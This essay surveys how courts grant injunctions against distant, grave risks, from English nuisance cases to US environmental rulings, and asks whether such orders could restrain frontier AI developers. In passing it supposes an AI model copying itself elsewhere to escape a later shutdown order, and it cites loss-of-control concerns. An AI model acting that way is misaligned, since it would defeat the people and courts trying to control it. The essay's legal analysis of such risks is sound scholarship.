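# Court Orders Against Serious but Distant Risks, and Whether They Could Restrain Advanced AI

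## How courts act before harm occurs

Courts in many countries can act before harm occurs, mainly by issuing an injunction, an order that requires a person, company or government to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or, in serious cases, prison. Most injunctions against future harm concern close, local threats, such as a neighbour's plan to dig beside a shared wall. But people and groups have also sued over hazardous experiments and over climate change, where the worst damage may be decades away and a great many polluters contribute to it. In 2025 and 2026 others went to court to halt or restrict the development of artificial intelligence.

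The power to make such orders grew out of equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to fill gaps in the ordinary law and that American courts inherited. The UK Supreme Court's *Wolverhampton City Council and others v London Gypsies and Travellers and others* (2023) shows how wide the power still is in England. Local councils had obtained injunctions against Travellers whom nobody could yet name and who had not yet threatened to camp anywhere. The court ruled that judges may grant such injunctions because only statute limits their power to grant injunctions, but that they should do so only when there is a compelling need that no other remedy meets. In hard cases, English lawyers therefore argue more about whether a court should grant an injunction than about whether it has the power to.

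### Why courts usually wait

Civil law mostly acts after harm has occurred. One person injures another, the injured person sues, and the court orders the wrongdoer to pay damages, a sum meant to make up for the loss. Judges have good reasons to prefer waiting, because after the harm they can see what it was, who caused it and how severe it was, and they don't risk banning something that would have turned out harmless.

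Compensation is little use when the harm is permanent, such as a death or an aquifer poisoned for centuries. Lawyers call harm irreparable when money could not make up for it, and judges apply the word strictly. *BC Supreme Court denies anticipatory injunction in racetrack dispute* (Zakreski, 2025) describes a Canadian case about a plan to clear a racetrack's barns for 60 to 90 days to get rid of rats. A society of horse owners feared that the closure would wreck its autumn season and perhaps the local industry. The judge found that a lost season was a real possibility but not probable, and held that the owners could recover any provable losses at trial.

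Damages are also an inadequate remedy when the defendant could never pay them. An English judge considered this problem in 2023, after protesters had barricaded themselves inside a University of Brighton office. The university could in theory have claimed its repair and legal costs as damages, but the judge thought it would never recover the money and counted that in favour of an injunction, according to the law firm Cooley's *High Court Endorses Seven Principles for Securing Precautionary Injunctions*. The ruling is weak authority for larger cases, because the sums were modest and the defendants were unidentified protesters. The same reasoning would still apply to a company whose product killed a million people, since it would be bankrupt long before it had compensated their families.

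### The kinds of order

A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment, but it need not last forever. The University of Brighton's final order, for example, ran for six months.

Either sort of order can forbid conduct or require it. English judges are less willing to order a defendant to act than to refrain. In *Vastint Leeds BV v Persons Unknown* (2018), the High Court judge Marcus Smith explained that an order to refrain merely obliges the defendant not to interfere with the claimant's rights, while an order to act obliges the defendant to do something. The distinction is not always clear, since a factory ordered to stop polluting a river may have to build a treatment plant to comply.

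A declaration is milder than an injunction because it states what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. The Environmental Law Institute, a US research organisation, says a declaration still binds the parties as a statement of their legal rights, though nobody faces punishment for ignoring it. Governments often comply anyway, which is one reason claimants ask for declarations when a judge might be reluctant to grant an injunction. American courts can also issue a writ of mandamus, which compels an official to carry out a duty that leaves no room for choice. It rarely helps against a distant risk, because officials usually have wide discretion over how to deal with such risks.

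### The American test and the English test

In the United States, a claimant who wants a preliminary injunction in a federal court has to show four things. The US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) is the standard source for them:

1. Success on the merits: the claimant will probably win the legal argument when the court decides the case.
2. Irreparable harm: without the order, the claimant will probably suffer such harm before that decision comes.
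3. Balance of hardships: refusing the order would hurt the claimant more than granting it would hurt the defendant.
4. Public interest: the order would serve the public.

In *Winter*, conservation groups wanted limits on naval sonar exercises off southern California because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient and required that the harm be likely. But it decided the case on other grounds, holding that even if the sonar did irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training and the public interest in defence outweighed it. The Court struck out the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. A claimant can therefore prove irreparable harm and still lose. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. According to a summary by the legal website Justia, she favoured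 a sliding scale, on which a claimant with a very strong legal case could get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm.

The majority thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and contrasted this with "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". That remark bears on new technology, but the justices did not lay down an easier test for new activities. The remark also concerned a statute meant to make agencies study environmental effects before they act, so ignorance of those effects was part of the harm that Congress wanted to prevent. An ordinary claim against a private company does not rest on such a statute.

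A court grants a permanent injunction only after the claimant has won, so it no longer considers the likelihood of success. The Supreme Court set out the remaining requirements in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute: the injury must be irreparable, money must be an inadequate remedy, the balance of hardships must justify the order, and the order must not harm the public interest. The Court left the decision to the trial judge's discretion, rejecting the court of appeals' view that an injunction should normally follow a win in a patent case.

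In English law, a claim to prevent a wrong that has not yet happened is called a *quia timet* action, from the Latin for "because he fears". In *Vastint*, the court granted an injunction to a landowner in Leeds that feared strangers would occupy its empty site with caravans, dump rubbish there and hold illegal raves. The judge, Marcus Smith, reduced the earlier cases to two questions. Is there a strong probability that the defendant will violate the claimant's rights unless the court intervenes? If the defendant did so, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that an emergency injunction at that point, with damages later, would be inadequate?

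The American list requires the judge to consider the public interest in every case. The English questions focus more on the two parties, and in *Hooper v Rogers* (1974) Lord Justice Russell described the aim as "justice between the parties". The question about an emergency injunction matters most when the harm would be sudden and irreversible. A landowner can apply to the court when the first caravan arrives, but someone who fears an explosion has no such moment to wait for. That is a strong argument for an early order, though the claimant must also prove that the explosion is probable.

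### A waste store beside a well

An invented case shows how these rules work together. The Doyles drink from a well on their farm. A company called Norfield buys the field uphill and announces that it will store 2,000 drums of used solvent there. The first drums are due in a month, and a trial is at least a year away. The Doyles sue and immediately ask for a preliminary injunction.

The judge first considers whether the Doyles have standing, the right to bring a case. They do, because the water is theirs, which gives them a personal stake. A campaigner in a distant city who objects to solvent stores in general would probably not have standing.

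The Doyles also need a legal right that the store would violate. Their natural claim is private nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land. Because no drum has arrived, lawyers would call it an anticipatory nuisance. If the solvent threatened a river that a whole town uses, the claim would be public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The Doyles might add a claim in negligence, the breach of a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. In *Private nuisance and ordinary use of land*, the law firm Forsters recommends that landowners consider negligence as an alternative, but it fits badly here because it normally requires damage that has already happened.

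The judge then hears evidence about the danger. The Doyles' expert testifies that drums of this type rust through in about ten years, that groundwater takes two more to reach the well, and that the solvent would stay in the rock for generations. Norfield's expert replies that a concrete lining and monthly inspections would catch any leak. The judge has to decide how likely the pollution is, how bad it would be, and whether twelve years is too far off for a court to act now. Judges have used many different formulas for how soon harm must be expected. The parties' conduct also matters. Following *Vastint*, an English judge would ask what the Doyles could do to protect themselves and what Norfield's statements show about its plans. Refusing to pay for the lining would weaken Norfield's case.

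Causation is easy to show if Norfield's solvent is the only one for miles. But if an old dump across the valley already leaks into the same groundwater, Norfield would argue that stopping its store could not save the well. American lawyers call this a problem of redressability, the requirement that a court order reduce the claimant's harm.

If the Doyles get this far, the judge considers what to order. A ban on the store might be a small burden on Norfield if it owns another site, but a heavy one if every hospital in the region depends on this one. A narrower order could forbid drums on the field until an independent engineer has certified the lining. The order must state clearly what Norfield may not do, because a breach would put the company in contempt. The preliminary injunction would last until the trial, where the judge would hear both experts in full and either make the order permanent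 or lift it.

Even when a claimant proves a nuisance, English judges have broad discretion to award damages instead of an injunction, as the Solicitors Journal's *New light on nuisance* explains. In a 2025 dispute over a London development that blocked the light to two flats, the judge awarded £500,000 and £350,000 and did not order the developer to take anything down, according to Maitland Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited*. Damages are a much less suitable remedy for poisoned drinking water than for lost light.

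Norfield could also end the case by credibly promising to remove the danger, since the court might then have nothing to order. A similar real dispute, *London Borough of Islington v. Elliott & Anor*, ended this way, according to Casemine's summary. The owners of a London house had complained since 2004 about ash trees in the neighbouring garden, which belonged to the council. The roots had done no damage yet, but expert evidence suggested that they would within a few years. The council ordered the trees' removal in December 2008, the homeowners sued in March 2009, and the trees came down in June. The trial judge thought that the homeowners would otherwise have won their injunction. The Court of Appeal held that the council's decision to remove the trees had already made an injunction unnecessary, and awarded the council its legal costs from the date of its defence onwards.

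### Catastrophic AI risk and the climate cases

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse might mean a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. ASIS International, a security association, describes loss of control as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the main concerns, but acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly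 understood. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction faces the same choice, with less freedom than a legislature to experiment.

Climate cases are the nearest large body of precedent, because judges in them have already faced most of these difficulties at once. The gravest harm lies in the future, its size depends on scientific projections, many actors contribute to it, and defendants argue that elected politicians should decide the matter. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, count more than 3,600 cases in 62 countries since 1986. However, climate claimants can measure a company's emissions and trace their effects through well-established physics, and nobody can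 yet do the equivalent for an AI catastrophe. Even with that advantage, of at least 49 challenges to a government's climate policy as a whole that reached a country's highest court, 18 ended in favour of climate action and 31 against. Courts have lately agreed to hear cases seeking to make companies cut their emissions or pay for their share of global warming, but by June 2026 none had ended in an order to do either.

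## What "imminent" means when harm lies years ahead

Judges usually refuse to act against a future harm unless it is imminent. In everyday English that means "about to happen", which would rule out an order against any harm ten years away. But courts have used the word in at least four senses, often without stating which. The invented dispute between the Doyles and Norfield, whose solvent would take about twelve years to reach the Doyles' well, shows how much the senses differ:

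1. Soon: the harm will arrive within a short time. Twelve years is not soon.
2. Nearly certain: the harm will come, at whatever date, unless someone prevents it. That is true of the well if the Doyles' expert is right about the rust and the groundwater.
3. Already under way: a process that leads to the harm has begun and will continue without any further decision. That becomes true once the drums are rusting in the field.
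4. Last chance: if the court waits, no later order will work. For the Doyles, that moment comes just before the solvent enters the rock, because nobody could get it out again.

### The waste heap and the farmhouse

The strict English test comes from *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885). A manufacturer used river water to make paper, and the defendants were heaping up waste upstream from alkali works, which made chemicals such as soda. No liquid had yet run out of the heap, but the manufacturer feared that some would reach the river and spoil the water, and asked the court to stop the dumping.

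The judge, Pearson, required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage, if it came, would be very substantial. He said he would almost require proof that the damage would be irreparable too. If a danger is so close that nobody can doubt what delay would cause, it is both soon and nearly certain. For any other danger, he thought the claimant should have to show that the damage, if it occurred "at any time", would come in a way that left him unable to protect himself. This is the "last chance" sense of "imminent", and it has no time limit. But Pearson still listed imminent danger as a condition, so it is debatable how much this helps someone who fears a distant harm.

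Pearson dismissed the manufacturer's claim with costs, because with proper care the defendants could keep the liquid out of the river, and somebody might discover a way to make the waste harmless before any of it flowed. But he left the manufacturer free to sue again if the waste did damage or the danger became imminent. Waiting was fairly safe, because a leaking heap gives some warning. A barrister in a later case contrasted this with a factory chimney about to fall on the house next door, which would come down in seconds and leave the householder no time to go to court.

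In that later case, *Hooper v Rogers*, a Cornish landowner named Digory Rogers used a bulldozer in December 1971 to deepen a track across a steep slope. At its nearest point, the track was about 80 feet from his neighbour Albert Hooper's farmhouse. The cut removed the hillside's support, so soil would slip, then the trees that held the slope together would fall, and eventually the erosion would undermine the house. A surveyor who visited three times in eighteen months saw erosion but could not tell when it would reach the house. The trial judge found a real probability that it would.

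Rogers's barrister argued that the damage had to be certain and imminent, according to the law report in *Claimant's Authorities Bundle for Hearing on 30 July 2025* (2025), a set of past cases that the energy company Uniper gave the High Court. He relied on *Fletcher* and on a 1961 decision, *Lemos v Kennedy Leigh*, in which the Court of Appeal had upheld a finding that a possible danger in 1962 was not imminent enough in 1959. The judges in *Lemos* seem to have taken "imminent" to mean "soon", although Hooper's barrister pointed out that the defendant there had also promised to take every possible precaution.

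The Court of Appeal sided with Hooper. Lord Justice Russell took "imminent" to mean only that a claimant must not ask for an injunction prematurely. Hooper's request was not premature, because Rogers had already dug the track and there was no evidence that anything except refilling it would save the house. The harm was already under way, and this might be the last chance to prevent it. Russell also did not require certainty, writing that "the degree of probability of future injury is not an absolute standard".

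*Hooper* is useful authority for seeking a court order against slow harm, but it has limits. The trial judge awarded Hooper £750 instead of ordering Rogers to refill the track, and the appeal was about whether the judge could have ordered the work. Rogers had also finished digging, so a surveyor could inspect the physical process at issue. Someone who fears an act that the defendant has not yet committed has less evidence to offer.

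### English and Canadian tests today

In *Vastint*, the Leeds trespass case, Marcus Smith treated the time left before the threatened wrong as one factor among several and adopted Russell's reading of "imminent". The date mattered little, since he found a strong probability that caravans would enter the site while accepting that it was impossible to say when. But he refused to include in the injunction people who might dump rubbish there, because the evidence about them was speculation. He also asked, as his second question, whether a later emergency injunction would be adequate, which in effect means asking whether this is the claimant's last chance to prevent the harm.

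Other English judges have used stricter words. In the Islington dispute over tree roots, Lord Justice Patten required a risk that was "both imminent and real", and held that a claimant who wants a permanent injunction must prove that the wrong will happen without it. This standard is much closer to "nearly certain". According to Cooley, the judge in the University of Brighton case noticed that the formulas differed and did not choose between them. The judge also said that the graver the likely consequences, the less readily a court should call a claim premature, provided there is at least some real risk.

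Judges look for similar evidence whichever formula they use. The barrister Nick Grant, in *Procedural aspects* (2020), lists what has persuaded them in trespass cases: earlier incidents at the site, a recent rise in their number, the defendant's attitude, and the failure of other precautions. Proof that trespass happens elsewhere is not enough. A claimant who fears an unprecedented harm has no earlier incidents to show, so must rely on predictions.

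The Canadian judge in the 2025 racetrack case set a higher bar. Zakreski reports that the horse owners needed clear evidence of a "highly probable event that will cause imminent harm" before the court would consider an injunction. Since the judge required high probability separately, "imminent" most likely meant "soon". Hooper might well have lost under this wording, because his surveyor could not give a date. But the racetrack case was a commercial dispute about the next few months, so the judge had no reason to consider harm that is slow and irreversible.

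### A threat that exists now

American waste law is more generous to claimants because Congress wrote a special test into the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Anyone may sue a person who has contributed to the handling or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The US Supreme Court gave the leading decision on those words in *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). KFC Western had found petroleum in the soil of its property and cleaned it up on the county's orders. Three years later it sued the previous owners, the Meghrigs, for the cost.

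The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the danger was over. They held that the threat must exist at the time of the lawsuit, although its impact may come later. A family that drinks from a contaminated well is in danger today, even if nobody falls ill for twenty years. This is close to the "already under way" sense, and the word "may" in the statute helps claimants who cannot prove that anyone will fall ill. (American courts also require an imminent injury for standing, but that is a separate body of law.)

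Lower courts have since rejected claims in which the danger depended on something that nobody had yet done. Segall, Gates and Maguire (2010) collect examples in *Defeating RCRA Claims Based on Failure to Establish That an Alleged Harm Is "Imminent"*, though they wrote for defence lawyers and chose cases that defendants won. In *Crandall v. Denver*, the claimants feared that de-icing fluid at an airport would give off a poisonous gas as it decomposed, but this would happen only if the airport resumed a practice it had stopped. The appeal court accepted that harm might be a long way off, but held that the present or imminent situation must create the risk, and that it was not enough that someone might one day do something dangerous with the waste. In another case, road salt had allegedly contaminated the groundwater under land where a company might build homes. The claim failed because nobody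 was drinking the water and, by the company's own account, the authorities would never approve it for drinking.

### A "real and immediate risk" to life

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government must take reasonable steps to protect people's lives if it knows, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to them. The test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which the European Court of Human Rights cited in its first ruling in *Oneryildiz v Turkey* (2002). In *Osman*, a teacher became obsessed with a pupil. After a series of attacks on the family's property, he shot the boy and killed his father. The court found that the police had not breached the right to life, because there was no decisive stage at which they should have known that the family faced a real and immediate risk. The "immediate" risk there was that a man might attack at any moment.

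The court applied the test to an industrial hazard in its final judgment in *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Four district councils in Istanbul shared a rubbish tip, and poor families had built homes beside it without permission. On 7 May 1991 a committee of experts reported that the tip broke technical regulations and endangered the people living nearby. Methane in the tip exploded on 28 April 1993, almost two years later. The blast buried more than ten houses, according to the court's factsheet, *Environment and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022), and 39 people died.

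The court held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. Even two partly dissenting judges agreed that the 1991 report had revealed such a risk, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. So a risk can be immediate two years before the disaster, if the dangerous conditions already exist and the explosion could come at any time. In the climate case *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court later went further and accepted that a risk could be "immediate" even if it would take decades to materialise.

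The judges in *Öneryıldız* knew that the warning had been right, because the deaths had already happened. A judge deciding on an injunction in May 1991 would have had only the experts' report. The human rights test also binds governments, not companies, but the duty covers any activity that could endanger life, "whether public or not", according to a summary on the environmental law portal InforMEA. A government could therefore breach that duty by failing to regulate a dangerous company.

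More recent judgments concern pollution that has gone on for years. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* describes a right-to-life ruling on the Terra dei Fuochi, an area of southern Italy where criminals dumped and burned waste. The court allowed claims only from living people who already had an illness associated with the pollution, which does little for someone who fears a future illness. But Strasbourg Observers (2026), commenting on an Italian landfill case, *Addonizio and Others v Italy*, sees a wider shift in which the court, once applicants show a sufficient connection with the environmental harm, increasingly examines whether the government assessed the risk properly and responded in proportion. If that continues, the expected date of the harm may matter less in such cases than the quality of the government's assessment.

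### When the act is near and the harm is not

Some dangerous acts are quick and irreversible but cause harm only years later. Suppose a laboratory plans to release an engineered fungus next month to kill crop pests, and independent biologists expect it to attack wheat within six years. Or suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. People would copy the file within hours, and no court could recover every copy. The fear is that someone will use the model to build a weapon years later.

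Both releases would happen soon, well before any harm. That gap matters because some legal wrongs are complete when the defendant acts, and others only when damage follows. The landowner in *Vastint* feared trespass, which is complete as soon as someone enters the land. A wheat farmer would probably sue in nuisance or negligence, which normally require damage, so the wrong would be six years away. Hooper had the same problem, because Rogers would commit no legal wrong against the farmhouse until it was physically damaged. Russell answered that a claim can be timely even when the wrong is not close.

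Whether either harm is nearly certain depends on the evidence. The fungus would spread without anyone's help, so biologists could test how it behaves on wheat. The weights would do harm only if somebody misused them, and the developer could cite the reasoning in *Crandall* about what someone might one day do with waste. The claimant could reply that when anyone in the world can use a model, misuse by somebody may be very likely even if misuse by any one person is not. The claimant would need to support this with evidence that the model helps people build weapons.

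Requiring harm to be already under way would give the worst results here. A court would refuse an order before the release because no process had begun, and an order after the release would be useless. *Crandall* offers a way to avoid this problem, because the judges accepted that an imminent situation could be enough, and a release planned for next month is arguably one.

The "last chance" sense fits both releases much better. As with the falling chimney, a release leaves no time for a second lawsuit, and an emergency injunction afterwards would achieve nothing. The defendants might argue, as in *Fletcher*, that somebody could discover a remedy before the damage comes, such as a fungicide or better defences against misuse. But Pearson could wait for a discovery because the manufacturer could return to court while the waste was still in its heap, whereas nobody could return the fungus to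 the laboratory after its release.

The argument is weaker against a developer that keeps its model on its own computers, because a court could still order a shutdown later. The claimant would need evidence that a later order might come too late, for example because thieves had already stolen the weights or the model had copied itself elsewhere. An American claimant who wants a preliminary injunction must also show, under *Winter*, that irreparable harm is likely to occur before the court decides the case. The attack might come long after that, so the claimant would have to persuade the judge that losing control of the weights is itself irreparable harm.

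### Would every risk become imminent?

If "imminent" can mean "last chance", the imminence requirement may seem to exclude no lawsuits. Opponents of a new pesticide, vaccine or power station can always imagine an irreversible disaster and argue that the last chance to prevent it is before the first use. Defendants would lose their protection against speculative lawsuits, and courts could end up reviewing every new technology before anyone used it.

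Timing is only one of the things a claimant has to prove. In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), a mine owner feared that refilling a nearby reservoir would flood its workings. Lord Hanworth held that a court with sufficient evidence of a coming injury should act at once, but that such a claim could not rest on "hypothetical facts". The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit had taken a similar approach in *Lake Erie & W. R. Co. v. City of Fremont, Ohio* (1899), where a city wanted to stop a railway from building an embankment on a river island because it might worsen floods. The court required clear proof that the embankment probably would, and held that a possibility did not justify interfering with the railway's use of its own land.

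The claimant also has to prove that this is the last chance, and for most technologies it is not. A regulator can withdraw a pesticide, and an operator can shut down a power station, though some of the damage may remain. Defendants can often postpone the last chance. The laboratory could begin with a trial in a sealed greenhouse, and the AI developer could promise the court 60 days' notice before publishing any weights. Either step would make an immediate injunction premature in Russell's sense.

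This answer works less well for catastrophic risks. If grave harm makes a court readier to act and "some real risk" is then enough, a claimant who fears millions of deaths might have to prove very little about probability. A defendant would insist on the "strong probability" that Marcus Smith required in *Vastint*. Neither *Hooper* nor *Vastint* settles how far the gravity of a harm can compensate for its low probability.

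## Small probabilities of very large harms

The argument for letting a harm's gravity make up for its low probability rests on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of losing a $10,000 shed has an expected cost of $6,000, while a 1% chance of losing a $100 million hospital has an expected cost of $1 million. Judges who acted only on harms that were more likely than not would protect the shed and leave the hospital at risk. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the American law professor Eric Johnson applies the same calculation to deaths, pointing out that a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people is equivalent to 100 certain deaths.

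Several American courts have accepted some version of this argument, although most of them had other reasons for their decisions too.

### A mine above a railway

The boldest statement of it comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co* (1946). An old mine tunnel in eastern Kentucky ran along a steep mountainside, 50 to 100 feet above a railway. Earlier miners had left pillars of coal in the tunnel to hold up the ground. When the war raised demand for coal, the mine's operators planned to remove them. The railway sued, fearing that the mountainside would slide onto its track. Four mining engineers testified to the danger and four denied it. The trial judge thought a slide possible or even probable, but he refused an injunction because only a coincidence would bring the rocks down on a passing train, and money could pay for damaged track.

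The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and told the trial judge to issue a permanent injunction. It accepted that the odds might well be against a disaster, but held that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, those words would forbid railways as well as mines, because every train journey carries some risk of death. But in this case a slide of some kind was fairly likely, even if a slide onto a train was not. The order also cost the coal companies little. It covered only the tunnel beside the track, where miners could recover about 20,000 tons of coal, worth about $12,000 to the companies at the profit and royalty in evidence. The companies remained free to mine a much larger quantity further inside the mountain.

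### Fibres in Lake Superior

An order cost much more in the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Reserve Mining crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, from which Duluth and other towns took their drinking water. The plant also released dust into the air, and both the waste and the dust contained fibres very similar to asbestos. Workers who breathed asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but nobody had established that swallowing it in water also caused cancer, or that the smaller amounts in Silver Bay's air were dangerous. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), the trial judge acknowledged that he could not quantify the hazard, and that asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear. Waiting for proof would therefore have left the towns exposed for about that long. After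 139 days of trial, he ordered the company to stop its discharges at once, which closed the plant. The appeal judges suspended his order two days later.

In their final ruling, the appeal judges found that nobody had yet proved any harm to health and that the danger was not imminent. The link to cancer rested on what they called an "acceptable but unproved medical theory", and they could not say that harm was more likely than not. But they held that the risk was grave enough to justify an order, and they fitted its terms to the evidence. Reserve Mining had to start reducing its air emissions immediately, because those looked like the greater threat, but it had a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close. The plant accounted for 12% of the nation's iron ore production, according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*, so an immediate shutdown would have been very costly. A later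 state ruling, *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, gives the deadline for ending the discharge into the lake as 15 April 1980, which means the towns lived with an unproved risk for up to five more years.

The Eighth Circuit chose to base its order about the lake on a federal statute rather than on judge-made nuisance law. The statute allowed the government to sue over water pollution that was "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the court read "endangering" to include potential harm. The case is therefore less helpful to a claimant who has no such statute.

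The Eighth Circuit interpreted the word by borrowing from Judge J. Skelly Wright's dissent in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead they added to petrol. In January 1975 an appeal court in Washington set the rules aside because the agency had no definite proof of harm, according to a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Congressional Record. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules in 1976 by five votes to four, and Wright wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that danger consists of both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one.

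In *Ethyl*, the court upheld rules made by a regulator, the EPA. The judges only had to decide whether the agency had assessed the risk reasonably, whereas someone seeking an injunction against a company usually wants the judge to assess the risk from scratch.

### The drums at Wilsonville

The Illinois Supreme Court considered the argument in an ordinary nuisance case, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). In 1977 the company had opened a landfill for toxic waste, partly inside the village and above an abandoned coal mine. It buried steel drums and paper bags containing arsenic, cyanide, pesticides and industrial chemicals called PCBs. Experts for the village testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals into the groundwater, and that some of them might mix and explode. The court gave little weight to the state's permits for the site because regulators had relied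 on the company's own inaccurate data. It upheld an order requiring the company to stop operating the landfill, dig up all the waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land.

The majority agreed with the company that a court should prevent a future nuisance only if the harm was highly probable, and then found that it was. Justice Howard Ryan concurred but thought this standard too strict. He wrote that the more severe the harm, the less probable it should have to be for a court to act. Otherwise, he reasoned, an extremely dangerous business could continue until a whole community faced certain disaster. This is probably the clearest judicial statement of the argument outside environmental statutes, but the result did not depend on it, and it does not bind later courts.

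### How small is too small?

*Winter*, the naval sonar case, is a serious obstacle to Ryan's approach in American federal courts, because a claimant who cannot show that irreparable harm is likely loses before the judge compares the hardships. On a strict reading, a 2% chance that a city would be destroyed before trial would fail the test, even if preventing it would barely burden the defendant. Justice Ginsburg's sliding scale would have been more generous to claimants, but Open Casebook's *Provisional Relief* records that only Justice Souter joined her dissent.

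*Winter* was about injured whales, though, and the justices did not discuss a small chance of mass death. It also concerned a preliminary injunction, while the railway in *Harris Stanley* obtained a permanent one after a full trial. A claimant could try to satisfy the test by describing the harm as exposure to a grave danger, which is certain, rather than the disaster itself. But if a judge accepted that description, the requirement would exclude few claims, since almost any risky activity exposes somebody to danger.

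Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in its *Kalkar* decision of 1978. A farmer had challenged the licence for a fast-breeder reactor, a kind that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, near his land on the lower Rhine. The court held that a nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one obliged the legislature to protect people. But the legislature did not have to exclude every conceivable accident, because that would rule out almost any use of technology. The court found it sufficient that the authorities could license a reactor only if, by the best current science, damage was practically impossible. All citizens had to bear the residual risk from uncertainties that "practical reason" could not remove.

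Under *Kalkar*, therefore, the gravity of a harm can make up for its low probability, but only down to a minimum probability. That minimum is much lower than the one in *Winter*, since a meltdown with a 2% chance of happening is clearly not practically impossible. The test's weakness is that the court gave no figure, so judges may disagree about which risks practical reason can ignore. In 2025 another German court, in *Lliuya v RWE*, thought that a chance of about 1% over 30 years of a flood damaging one house was too small to support a claim.

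### A formula for deciding before trial

A judge who has to rule on a preliminary injunction faces a further uncertainty, because nobody knows yet who will win the case. Judge Richard Posner offered a formula for this in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute about a contract to distribute surgical staplers. The court should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

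P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial. Hp is the harm the claimant will suffer if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

Suppose that a refusal would cost the claimant $5 million, an injunction would cost the defendant $2 million, and the claimant has a 40% chance of winning. The expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction is 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. The expected cost of wrongly granting it is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million. Under the formula, the judge should grant the injunction even though the claimant will probably lose at trial. Any chance of winning above 2 ÷ (5 + 2), or about 29%, would be enough.

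It is easy to misread P as the chance that the physical harm will happen. P is only the chance that the claimant is legally right. The chance of physical harm affects Hp, because a harm that may never happen has to be discounted. If L is the loss from a disaster and q is the chance that it happens before trial unless the judge intervenes, then Hp = q × L, and the test becomes

P × q × L > (1 − P) × Hd

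Suppose a company plans to open an explosives depot beside a town. An explosion would cause $10 billion in harm, and keeping the depot closed until trial would cost the company $4 million. The residents say the depot is a nuisance, and the company replies that its licence gives it a complete legal defence.

| Chance that the residents win (P) | Chance of an explosion before trial (q) | P × q × L | (1 − P) × Hd | Injunction? |
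|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 1,000 | $4 million | $2.4 million | Yes |
| 40% | 1 in 5,000 | $0.8 million | $2.4 million | No |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $3.6 million | No |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $3.6 million | Yes |

The outcome depends on both probabilities. Even a strong legal case fails if the explosion is improbable enough, while a much more likely explosion can make up for a weak case.

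The two probabilities are often linked, although the table treats them as independent. If nuisance law requires harm to be highly probable, as the Wilsonville majority held, then residents facing a one-in-1,000 chance of an explosion will almost certainly lose at trial. P might fall from 40% to 1%, which would make the left side $100,000 and the right side $3.96 million. The low physical probability counts against the residents twice, because it reduces the expected harm and also weakens their legal claim. Under Ryan's rule, a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a town might itself be a nuisance, and P could stay high. A claimant who fears an improbable catastrophe therefore needs a favourable rule about what counts as a legal wrong, which no formula for preliminary injunctions can provide.

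Estimating P early is also difficult. Bray (2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*) distinguishes preliminary injunctions that preview the final decision from those that keep the court's options open. He argues that a preview is useful only when mistakes do little harm, whereas preserving options is useful whenever one side could exploit the delay before trial to limit what the court can eventually order. An irreversible catastrophe is an extreme example of such a limit, which suggests that judges facing that risk should worry less about predicting the winner and more about whether they will still be able to order an effective remedy.

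### When the harm is human extinction

The formula stops working when the possible loss, L, is infinite, because the left side is then infinite for any P and q above zero. A judge would have to grant an injunction even if the claimant's legal case had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and the danger had a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring.

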